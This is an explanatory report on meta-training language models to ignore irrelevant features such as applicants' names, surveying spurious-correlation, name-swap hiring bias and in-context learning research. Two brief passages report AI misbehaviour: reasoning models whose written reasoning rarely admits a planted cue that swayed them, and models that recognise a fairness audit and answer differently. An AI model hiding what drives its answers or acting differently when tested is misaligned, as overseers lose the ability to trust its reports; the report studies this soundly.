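# Meta-training language models on in-context examples so that they ignore irrelevant features such as names

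## What does it mean for a model to learn from examples, and when is a feature irrelevant?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developers set during pretraining by having it repeatedly predict the next word in a very large body of writing. People then use the model by writing a prompt, which is text for it to continue. If the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, the model can often solve a new case, even if nobody trained it on that task.

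The examples may share features that should not affect the answer, such as the names of the people they describe, and the model may still rely on them. Meta-training is one proposed remedy. Developers would train the model further on many small sets of examples, built so that names and similar features do not help predict the answer, and hope that it learns to ignore such features in new tasks as well. There is little direct evidence on whether this works in large pretrained models. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related problems, where researchers use a few terms fairly precisely.

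### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

Suppose an employer wants to sort short CV summaries for a bookkeeping job, and writes this prompt:

```
Alice. Six years in payroll, accounting certificate. → qualified
Boris. One year in retail, no certificate. → not qualified
Adam. Four years in bookkeeping, accounting certificate. → qualified
Bella. Three years as a driver, no certificate. → not qualified
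Bruno. First job, no certificate. → not qualified
Anna. Nine years in an audit firm, accounting certificate. → qualified
Beth. Five years in bookkeeping, accounting certificate. →
```

The six solved lines are the context examples, and the last line, which has no label yet, is the query. A capable model will continue the text with one of the two labels. This is in-context learning, which means learning a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named this ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They typically put 10 to 100 examples in a prompt, as many as would fit.

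Finetuning is the older method. The employer would collect labelled CVs, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands according to Brown and colleagues, and train the model further on them, which adjusts its weights. After that, the prompt would only need to contain Beth's CV. A model uses in-weights learning when it answers this way, only from what training has stored in its weights and regardless of any examples in the prompt. Finetuning is something developers do to a model, while in-weights learning describes where an answer comes from. Meta-training is a kind of finetuning meant to change how the model uses context examples.

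Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning without training* that it is still largely unknown how a model with fixed weights can learn. They offer a partial explanation for the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. In their analysis, running a transformer block with the examples in the prompt is mathematically equivalent to running it without them after a small change to the weights of one of its layers. The examples thus act like a weight update that lasts only as long as the prompt does.

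Experimenters can tell the two kinds of learning apart with tests in which only one of them can produce the right answer. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to classify. To test in-context learning, they used characters the model had never seen and reassigned the labels 0 and 1 for every sequence, so stored knowledge was useless. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels and kept the query's character out of the context. In most of their experiments, models gained one ability at the expense of the other. The same model kept both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in natural language. *Invariant Learning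 Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses a similar pair of tests, with rare symbols to test learning from the prompt, and common symbols, with the answer missing from the prompt, to test recall.

In-context learning and in-weights learning are less separate than the tests make them look. In-context learning uses the weights as well as the context, as *Breaking through the learning plateaus of in-context learning in Transformer* (2023) points out, whereas in-weights learning uses the weights alone. The employer's prompt doesn't explain what bookkeeping is, or that payroll work is close to it. The model uses what it learned about both in pretraining, and it may also use associations with names that it learned there.

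Models also generalise differently from information in their prompt than from information they are finetuned on. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities. After finetuning on sentences that put the name before the description, the model scored near zero at supplying the name from the description, but it scored close to the maximum when the same sentences were in its prompt. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, which used artificial languages defined by formal rules, finetuning beat in-context learning for most models when the test came from the same language as the examples.

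*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that transformers tended to apply rules when generalising from information in their weights, but to rely on similarity to the examples when generalising from context. This matters for names because a model that judges by overall similarity can go wrong when the examples resemble the query in an irrelevant way, such as having a similar name. The paper also suggests that training on natural language can overcome or even reverse the tendency to rely on similarity in context, so the result can't be assumed to hold for large language models.

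### How a name comes to predict a label

In the employer's prompt, all the applicants whose names begin with A are qualified and all those whose names begin with B are unqualified. The initials stand for two groups of names, which in real CVs might be names more common among men or among women, or in different ethnic groups. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) uses a similar hiring task that lists each applicant's name, years of experience, degree and number of referrals.

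Two rules therefore fit the six examples equally well, one based on experience and the certificate and the other on the name, but they give different answers for Beth. *Hard battles and easy victories in robustifying NLP models* (He, 2022) gives a similar case with film reviews, where every positive example happens to end in an exclamation mark and every negative one in a full stop or ellipsis. "Ends with an exclamation mark" then fits the examples as well as "recommends the film", but the two hypotheses give different answers for a negative review such as "Complete waste of two hours of my time!"

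Such an alignment can arise by chance, and in short prompts the chance is not small. If a coin toss decides whether each of n examples gets a name from group A or B, the names line up perfectly with the labels, in one direction or the other, with probability 2 × (1/2)^n. For six examples that is 1 in 32. If an employer instead uses exactly three names from each group and three CVs for each label, but assigns the names at random, perfect alignment is more likely, occurring in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 1 in 10. Other features of a CV, such as its length, layout or home town, can also line up with the labels. With twenty unrelated two-valued features, each assigned by coin toss, the chance that at least one matches the labels of six examples perfectly is about 47 percent. Whether a model would use such a pattern is a separate question. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*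 (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general point that limited data often fit several hypotheses equally well.

An irrelevant feature can also align with the labels because of past bias. The employer may have copied the labels from the files of a recruiter who used to reject applicants from group B regardless of their experience. Adding examples makes a chance alignment less likely, but more examples from the same files would repeat the recruiter's bias.

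Both cases produce a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and the answer that holds in some data but need not hold elsewhere. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives a similar account of the common intuition, that such features are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. Statisticians use the term more strictly, for a link that is not causal and that arises by coincidence or because a third factor influences both sides. A link can be spurious in this stricter sense and still be stable enough to make predictions with. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the moon but don't cause each other.

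Bell and Wang also surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the term in practice, and found that very few rely on a formal causal definition. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a person would not use it, or because it does harm. Only some of these objections apply to the biased recruiter. If the same recruiter goes on labelling CVs, the name will keep predicting the labels on new data, and an employer who measures accuracy against those labels will see nothing wrong. The objections that do apply are that the name is irrelevant to the task and that using it harms people. Judging relevance requires defining the task. In the CV example, the correct answer is whether the applicant is qualified for the job, regardless of what a recruiter decided.

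### Irrelevant features and necessary features

A model should ignore some features that have a suspicious link to the label, but not all of them. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares two words that may predict the verdict of a film review. "Titanic" may be linked to positive reviews because famous films tend to get good ones, but replacing the title would not change the verdict. "Not" may be linked to negative reviews, and removing it from "not good" reverses the meaning. A model should therefore take "not" into account without calling every review that contains it negative.

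They make this precise with two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature, in a text that has both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that inserting the feature would produce the label, in a text that has neither. Write Y(x) for the label the text would have if the feature were set to x, with the rest of the text held fixed:

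PN = P( Y(other than x) ≠ y, given that the feature is x and the label is y )

PS = P( Y(x) = y, given that the feature is not x and the label is not y )

Averaging over many texts gives a feature a single probability of necessity (PN) and a single probability of sufficiency (PS). Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so any feature that cannot determine the label by itself is spurious to some degree. Such a feature is irrelevant if its PN is low, and necessary but not sufficient if its PN is high.

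The employer's prompt contains one of each. Alice would still be qualified if the name on her CV were Beth, and Boris would still be unqualified if the name on his were Alice, so the name has a PN and a PS of zero. The word "no" predicts the labels in the prompt as perfectly as the names do, since it occurs in all three rejected CVs and in none of the others. But "no certificate" is a real reason for rejection and "no gaps in employment" is not, so a model has to consider both the word and what follows it. Invariance, meaning that the answer stays the same when the feature changes, is therefore the right goal for the name but not for "no".

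Even this classification holds only on average. Joshi and colleagues note that the sentiment of "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" depends entirely on the film title.

Their experiments suggest that the distinction matters for training too. They finetuned RoBERTa-large, an earlier and much smaller language model, to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence, and the necessary feature was the share of its words that also occur in the first. They balanced the data so that neither feature predicted the label, then trained on examples with one value of the feature and tested on examples with the other. Accuracy barely changed for the exclamation marks but differed widely for word overlap, despite the balancing. Deleting information about overlap from the model's internal representation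 also hurt its performance on the hardest cases, while deleting information about punctuation did not.

These related results come from finetuning for a single task, so they don't test meta-training, but the reasoning carries over. Balanced data reflect how an irrelevant feature really relates to the label, since it has no bearing on the label once the accidental link is removed. This isn't true of a necessary feature, which does bear on the label. The argument assumes that the irrelevant feature is also unrelated to the features that matter, but in real CVs a name may well be related to them.

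Balancing can make a model ignore a feature, so that its answer does not depend on it, without removing every trace of the feature from the model's internal representation. After balancing, the exclamation marks were harder to recover from RoBERTa's internal representation, but a simple classifier could still detect them there with 97.7 percent accuracy.

### Two sources of reliance on names

Suppose a model labels Beth "not qualified" but would have accepted the same CV from Anna. Pretraining may have stored an association in the weights between group B names and poor qualifications or lower-status jobs. Or the model may have learned the pattern from the six context examples, in which every group B candidate was rejected.

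Changing the prompt helps show whether a difference comes from the weights or the prompt. If Beth and Anna still get different answers when the prompt contains no examples, the cause lies in the weights. If the difference appears only with the six examples, and reverses when the employer swaps the names so that every B is qualified, it comes from the prompt. The two can also act together, for instance when the pattern in the prompt matches a bias already in the weights. In a related observation about GPT-3, Brown and colleagues noted that a prompt with only an instruction avoids spurious correlations unless they occur very broadly across the pretraining text.

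Experiments support treating these as separate influences, although they did not involve names. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition, where the examples only show the model which familiar task to perform, from task learning, where the model learns a new link between inputs and labels. Across three families of models, task recognition alone gave fair performance but did not improve with larger models or more examples, while task learning improved with both. A larger model might therefore also be better at learning an accidental link between names and labels, but this is an inference they did not test.

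Flipping the labels in the examples tests whether a model follows the prompt or what it learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the examples labeled positive texts negative and negative texts positive. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels. Larger ones followed the prompt, so their accuracy, scored against the true labels, fell well below 50 percent, though that of the GPT-3 models fell only to chance level. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for small models, whose answers matched the flipped labels 51.6 percent of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6 percent on another, which is about chance. So a model's training can keep it from following the examples even when all of them contradict what it learned.

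The nearest illustration with names is an experiment by Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. They model the answer to an input as a mixture,

f = α·g + (1 − α)·h,

where g is a prediction from the query alone, using stored knowledge, h is a prediction from the labels in the context, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance for that input. In their theory training shifts α towards whichever prediction has the smaller error, so that stored knowledge wins out on inputs the model has met often. To see whether something similar happens in a real language model, they finetuned Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions and answers about where people live, among them that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then put a contradicting statement in the prompt, that the person lives in an invented city, Kjheergg, and asked again.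 Before finetuning the model had answered "Kjheergg" for all eight people. Afterwards it did so for four. For Kaitlyn and one other person it gave the memorised city, and for the remaining two a garbled word. With a well-known city such as Toronto in the prompt, it nearly always followed the prompt.

The experiment is tiny, and it tests a fact about one person, a home town, whereas a prejudice is a generalisation about a group. Still, it shows that an association between a name and an answer can override explicit text in the prompt once it is in the weights. In this case the association came from finetuning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) treats biases from pretraining and biases from finetuning as separate problems. If the employer balanced the names across the six examples, that would remove the pattern from the prompt but would not change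 what the weights already associate with the name Beth.

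## How much do language models rely on names and other irrelevant features?

Language models rely on irrelevant features, but how much depends heavily on the feature, the task and the model. The clearest experiments on in-context examples date from 2023 and used models that are now very old. Experiments that swap names in hiring, lending and medical decisions test much newer models, but their prompts contain no solved examples, so they measure only associations stored in the weights.

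### Accidental patterns in the context examples

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used ambiguous prompts like the employer's. They gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen context examples, eight for each label, in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, all the reviews with label 1 were positive reviews of films, and all those with label 0 were negative reviews of restaurants. They then tested the models on 1,200 queries where the features disagreed, such as positive reviews of restaurants, just as the features in Beth's CV disagree. They counted how often the models' answers matched each feature. A score of 50 percent means the model prefers neither.

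Both versions of GPT-3 relied much more on the sentiment of a review than on its length, its final punctuation mark or the presence of a word such as "food". For online comments, they showed no clear preference between whether the comment was toxic and which gender, religion, race or sexuality it mentioned. A model that ignored the group would have followed toxicity nearly every time, so this result suggests that the models may have relied on the group. However, a score near 50 percent can also come from a model that has not learned the task and is guessing. The test also used mentions of groups rather than people's names, so it did not directly measure reliance on names.

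On harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow features like word overlap, while the version that OpenAI had finetuned to follow instructions used the intended feature. Finetuning may therefore change which pattern a model infers from ambiguous examples. But the two versions also differed in their pretraining data, and Si and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

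Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, added an irrelevant word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the context examples that had one label, and then to queries whose correct answer was the other label. With four ordinary context examples, OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, judged the sentiment of 96.0 percent of film reviews correctly. Its accuracy fell to 75.4 percent with the added word and 62.3 percent with the added sentence. On another set of film reviews, the added word reduced the accuracy of GPT-2 large, an older and weaker model, from 63.5 to 22.0 percent. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the model must have been following the word on most queries. When Tang and colleagues put the addition only in the examples or only in the queries, accuracy changed by only a few points, which shows that the link between the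 addition and the label caused the large drops.

In a prompt with eight examples, putting the addition in one example lowered accuracy more than putting it in four. This is hard to explain if models just track how often a feature and a label occur together. Models also used writing style as a shortcut, and their accuracy fell when the examples with one label were in Shakespearean English. A shortcut based on style is more realistic than a stray sentence, since the CVs of different groups of people may well differ in style.

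Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, compared in-context learning with finetuning on seven two-label tasks. They used short inputs as the examples of one label and long inputs as the examples of the other. They either gave five open models, with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, sixteen such examples in the prompt or finetuned them on 200. Under both methods the models learned to use length, and did worse on queries that were unusually long or short for their label. With in-context learning, the effect generally appeared at around eight examples and grew stronger with more, up to 32, the most they tried. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the two labels was enough to produce the effect.

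More examples from the same biased files could therefore make things worse for the employer, because they give the model more evidence for the wrong rule. Schoch and Ji also found that when finetuning had given a model a length bias, examples in the prompt with the opposite pattern could counteract it.

### Are larger and newer models less susceptible?

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on planted features, which would fit the earlier finding that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels. Their results only partly support this conclusion. The smallest model, GPT-2 base, lost almost no accuracy to the planted word, but its accuracy was about 50 percent to begin with, so it had little to lose. Among the OPT models, the largest lost the most accuracy on one set of film reviews. But on product reviews with the planted sentence, it lost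 35 points, while the three smaller ones lost between 49 and 59.

Later work has not found a clear trend either. Schoch and Ji saw no consistent effect of size in OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), which deals with finetuning, reports that Llama 2 with 13 billion weights was less robust than the version with 7 billion on restaurant and shop reviews where the style predicted the label. It also reports that the newer Llama 3 did worse than Llama 2 on some subtle patterns.

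Two studies from 2025 tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) began the prompt with easy multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then put the square next to an option that could be wrong in the query. They also tried six other kinds of cue, including a professor's opinion. Across the cues, the three reasoning models switched to the suggested answer about 10 to 30 percent of the time, though some models resisted particular cues. Small, meaningless variations changed only 1 to 5 percent of answers.

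When DeepSeek-R1 switched because of the square, its written reasoning acknowledged this in only 25 percent of cases, so reading the reasoning would not reliably reveal when a model uses a name. But the square is an imperfect stand-in for a name because it marks an answer directly, and a model could reasonably take it for part of the format the user wants. Some of the written reasoning gave this explanation.

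Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, separated the influence of in-context examples from that of the weights. They asked models that accept images, including Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera. The irrelevant features included the order of the options and asterisks around one of them. For each feature, they measured how much more accurate a model was when the feature pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to the wrong one. They measured this with no in-context examples, with 25 examples in which the feature was uninformative, and with 25 in which it always pointed to the right answer.

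The misleading examples significantly widened the gap only in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for correct answers. Many gaps, including some in the other models, were already large without any examples. Fixing the examples alone would therefore have left much of the problem. But the test used only 100 questions, so it might have missed small effects of the examples.

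These studies show that models from 2025 can still pick up an irrelevant pattern from examples in their context. However, the cues in these studies are much more conspicuous than a name on a CV. Nobody seems to have published a version of Si and colleagues' experiment that uses names as one of the two features and tests a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Names that predict nothing

A name can also affect an answer when it has no link to the label. In *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023) took prompts with five context examples and replaced the main character's name with others from a list of 4,250 first names. The tasks were short reasoning puzzles, questions about family relationships and school mathematics problems. In a typical puzzle, Alice has a ball and goes to the kitchen, and the model has to say where the ball is, which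 doesn't depend on her name.

When Goodarzi and colleagues changed the names in both the examples and the query, the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion weights, changed by between −2.7 and +8.0 points, depending on the name. Changing the names only in the examples had a smaller effect.

The +8.0 figure also overstates the effect of a single name. It comes from running each puzzle with each of the ten best names and taking the majority answer, and a majority vote can raise accuracy by itself. On the same puzzles, even the worst name beat the original prompt by 2.6 points. The replacement put one name in all the examples, so it changed how often names recurred as well as which names appeared. Comparing the best name with the worst avoids both problems, and that difference was about 6 points on the puzzles used to choose the names.

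On the mathematics problems, the names changed test accuracy by less than one point, but the model solved only about a tenth of those problems. On the family questions, the worst name lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on the data used to select it but did not lower it on new data. The best and worst names also differed from task to task. Goodarzi and colleagues checked whether the effect was explained by a name's frequency, its length in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) or how unlikely the whole prompt was under the model, and none did.

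This looks more like general instability than prejudice or a learned pattern. Other changes that should be harmless have similar effects. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) found that moving the block of context examples within the prompt was enough to change the predictions of ten open models, with the smaller ones most affected. Goodarzi and colleagues' results come from two models, the other being GPT-J with 6 billion weights, and no one seems to have published a replication on recent models.

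### Context examples and the treatment of groups

Researchers have tested in several studies whether adding examples to a prompt changes how equally a model treats groups of people. In *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023) tested twelve models on guessing a person's occupation from a biography, judging the sentiment of tweets and detecting toxic posts. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between groups in recall, the share of texts with a given label that the model labelled correctly.

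Adding ten random examples improved performance about 70 percent of the time but made the models less fair about 60 percent of the time. Some of the changes were very large. When Llama 2 13B Chat judged toxic posts, the gap between the racial groups the posts were about rose from 6.5 points with no examples to 29 points with ten random examples and 51 points with ten examples chosen for their variety.

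Aguirre and colleagues tried balancing prompts by gender, with five biographies of women and five of men. These prompts did better than prompts with biographies of only one gender but did not consistently improve fairness. This is a weak test of balancing because five biographies of each gender could not cover all eight occupations, so gender could still predict occupation within the prompt. An employer who wants to prevent this has to balance the names within each label, not just across the whole prompt.

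Guo, Gao and colleagues studied methods that choose context examples to make a model more accurate in *The Silent Amplifier* (AAAI 2026). They wrote sentences about people's emotions that contained a first name or a pronoun, and asked models to identify the emotion. With OPT-13B, choosing examples similar to the query instead of random ones raised average accuracy from 82 to 87 percent. But the largest difference in recall between sentences about men and about women also rose, from 17 to 21 points, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have picked the less fair prompt.

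The examples could reverse a gap. Without them, OPT-6.7B recognised sadness in 52 percent of the relevant sentences about women and 68 percent of those about men. With one set of examples, the figures were 88 and 42 percent. Guo and colleagues found that examples amplify bias, but this applies mainly to the most biased sets. In several models, the most biased set produced more bias than the model ever showed without examples, but an average set produced much less.

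Both studies mostly used models released by 2023. They also did not control whether group and label were linked within the prompt, so the models may have learned a false rule about a group, or the examples may have changed their answers in some other way. Even so, the larger gaps show that an employer cannot assume a model that treats groups equally without examples will still do so with them.

### Name swaps in hiring, lending and medical decisions

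Economists have long tested employers by sending them identical applications under different names. Researchers apply the same idea to language models in the name swap test, where they run an input twice with only the name changed and compare the outputs. The prompts in the studies below contain no context examples.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model decided whether to call back candidates in 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back the candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. A large field experiment with American employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

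None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, with Llama 3.1 8B showing the largest gap, at 3.01 points. Two more favoured Black names by 0.4 points, which could be chance given the number of tests, and the remaining four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant difference. The results for gender were similar, with GPT-3.5 favouring men and most later models favouring women. The study includes only one model from 2023, so it can't establish a trend over time, but it does show that the direction of the bias varies between models.

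A model can be influenced by names even if its average gap is small. GPT-3.5 gave the two candidates different answers in 5.8 percent of the pairs, but many of these differences went in opposite directions and cancelled out. Among the later models, including those with no significant gap, the share ranged from 2.3 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 15.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this may be random variation in the software, since models can give different answers to identical requests even on their most predictable setting. Whatever the cause, this instability can hurt one applicant even if it helps another.

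The most recent models do better. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, credit files and emergency patients. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it and ranked it against others. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error well under one point. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but this could be chance.

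The study had enough data to rule out all but a very small penalty for Black applicants in hiring rankings, but it could have missed a penalty several times as large in the medical rankings. When the models ranked identical applications under different names and then had to say what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. They also ranked all such applications equally. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, where the models volunteered this description only 2 percent of the time.

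The order of the list, which is also irrelevant, mattered at least as much as the names, and the applicant who came first gained about a tenth of a position. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) reports that changing details of the context, such as the year or the writing style, shifted the stereotyped choices of thirteen models, and that similar changes affected their answers in exploratory hiring and lending scenarios.

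The evidence on salary estimates is less reassuring, though it comes from older models. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, keeping work history, education and skills the same. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, all estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1 to 3 percent on average. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women when deciding whom to call back, so a bias in one kind of decision does little to predict bias in another.

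Names account for only part of the salary gap. The versions also differed in pronouns, titles such as "Mrs." and descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues kept the descriptions the same, a male name, title and pronoun together raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Results often depend on how a text conveys identity (*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, 2026). *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured women when a request stated the person's gender, but mostly did not when the request only implied it.

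Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found that post-training, in which developers finetune a model to follow instructions and human preferences, affects such biases more than pretraining does. They tested 29 models on profiles for 177 occupations that stated each candidate's group outright. Post-trained models chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than otherwise identical White ones. These models chose disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others.

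In a comparison of ten pretrained models with their post-trained versions, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disadvantage for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. This is partly because the pretrained models hardly distinguished between candidates. Post-training also made the effects of qualifications three to five times as large, so a model that seems fair before post-training may be responding to very little in the profile.

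## How would the training work, step by step?

The training would be ordinary finetuning on a large number of prompts like the employer's. Researchers have meta-trained models for other purposes since 2021, and training a model to ignore names would reuse most of their procedure. It would also control how names correlate with answers in the training data.

### The methods it builds on

In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) collected 142 datasets, mostly for classifying texts and answering questions. They finetuned GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million weights and is tiny by current standards, on part of the collection. To make a training sequence, they picked one dataset at random, drew k + 1 examples from it (k was usually 16) and joined them into a single text. The model read the first k examples with their answers and had to predict the answer to the last one. Only that last answer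 counted towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Training therefore had the same form as in-context learning.

They trained the model on 61 large datasets and tested it on 26 small ones that it had not seen in training. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.3 out of 100. When they finetuned the same model on the same datasets without context examples, it scored 35.6. So the model benefited from practice at learning from examples, not just from seeing more tasks.

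The gain did not extend to paraphrase detection when the model was trained only on other tasks. It also depended heavily on the variety of the training tasks. Training on thirteen datasets of many different types gave a score of 45.6, while training on thirteen that covered only sentiment, topics and hate speech gave 38.8, about the same as no meta-training. If this carries over to names, a developer who trained only on CVs would probably teach the model little about learning from examples in general.

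Min and colleagues got their best results from a variant that computes how likely the input is given each label, then picks the label that makes the input most likely. This variant looks badly suited to ignoring names, because the input includes the name. If the context examples make "Beth" a more likely name for an unqualified applicant than for a qualified one, that directly raises the score for labeling Beth unqualified.

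Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, independently developed nearly the same method. Their prompts also contained an instruction, such as "Is the comment positive?". They tested the method on BinaryClfs, a collection of 204 yes-or-no classification tasks, 73 of which they kept for testing. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 50 percent. With five context examples, two sizes of GPT-2 scored about 58 before the training, and 67.4 and 69.8 after it, an average gain of 10.6 points. Models finetuned on the same tasks with the instruction alone reached 62.9 and 66.3, so the context examples account for only about 4 points of the gain.

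Their result on the order of the examples is closer to the names problem. Order should not affect the answer, but it often does in models without this training. Chen and colleagues drew examples at random for every training query, so both the selection and the order varied. After training, the variance in accuracy due to order fell by 83 percent on BinaryClfs, and the variance due to the choice of examples fell by 40 percent. They suspect that the variety in training caused both improvements, though they did not test this separately. Meta-training therefore made the model less sensitive to something irrelevant that varied at random in the training data. However, order is a property of the prompt, and it might be easier for a model to ignore than information about a person.

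A weakness of both methods is that the model can often answer the query from the instruction, or from labels like "positive" and "negative", without using the examples. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that positive reviews might have the label "foo" in one prompt and a random number in another. The model then had to work out what the symbols meant from the examples. They trained Flan-PaLM, a family of instruction-following models with 8 to 540 billion weights, on 22 datasets with about 30,000 symbols, then tested it on 11 other datasets with symbols that were not used in training.

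Symbol tuning raised the accuracy of a model with 62 billion weights from 50.5 to 60.3 percent on test prompts that had symbols for labels and no instruction, and from 57.0 to 71.4 percent on prompts that had symbols but explained the task. It also raised how often the model followed flipped labels, where the examples call positive texts negative, from 23.8 percent to 57.5 percent, which is slightly above chance. The longer version of *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* includes a control in which the same model got an equal amount of extra training on ordinary instructions. That model followed flipped labels only 24.2 percent of the time, so the improvement came from the symbols.

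Symbol tuning could make a model either less or more sensitive to names. It makes the model rely less on what its weights associate with the labels, which should help against a stored prejudice. But it also makes the model follow the examples more closely, without teaching it which feature to follow when two match the labels. If every group B applicant in the prompt was rejected, a symbol-tuned model might pick up that pattern more readily than it would have before tuning. This is an inference, because Wei and colleagues did not test prompts with an accidental pattern.

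Some experimental evidence supports the helpful effect. *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT on whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair shared many words, which makes models more likely to answer "yes". With 32 context examples labelled "Yes" and "No", ChatGPT was right 72.65 percent of the time, but its accuracy was 26.7 points lower where the correct answer was "no". With the labels changed to "A4" and "B6", accuracy was 74.5 percent and the gap was 1 point.

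This happened without any training, but it needed a fair number of examples. With four examples and symbols for labels, accuracy was only 44.7 percent, worse than guessing. All the sentence pairs in the prompts shared many words, whatever their label, so the shortcut must have come from the model's weights, not from the examples. The experiment shows that symbols can suppress a stored shortcut, but it does not test what they do when the examples suggest one.

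The idea of meta-training models to ignore names has no clear originator, and the nearest proposal on the alignment forums has a different aim. In *Training Model to Predict Its Own Generalization*, Tianyi Qiu, mentored by Alex Cloud and Fabien Roger, trained models to predict how finetuning would change their own answers. The context examples came from one domain, such as career advice, and the query from another, such as financial advice. The target was the answer that a copy of the model gave after finetuning on data like the context examples. Qiu trained on pairs drawn from 50 domains and held out another 50. The method worked for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights but not for one with 0.5 billion. In training against names, too, the right answer to the query need not be the one that best continues the pattern in the context.

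### What the loss rewards

All these methods reduce the same quantity. Write S for the context examples, x for the query, y for its correct answer and θ for the model's weights. The loss is

L(θ) = average of −ln p(y | S, x; θ),

where p(y | S, x; θ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer after reading the examples and the query, and the average runs over all the training prompts. A model that is certain of the correct answer has a loss of 0. One that guesses between two labels has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is a natural one. After each batch of prompts, the training software changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

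This formula can stay the same for names. A model reaches the lowest possible loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. If group B applicants are less often qualified among prompts that otherwise look the same, such a model will take the name into account. What the model learns therefore depends on how the developer combines names, context examples and answers.

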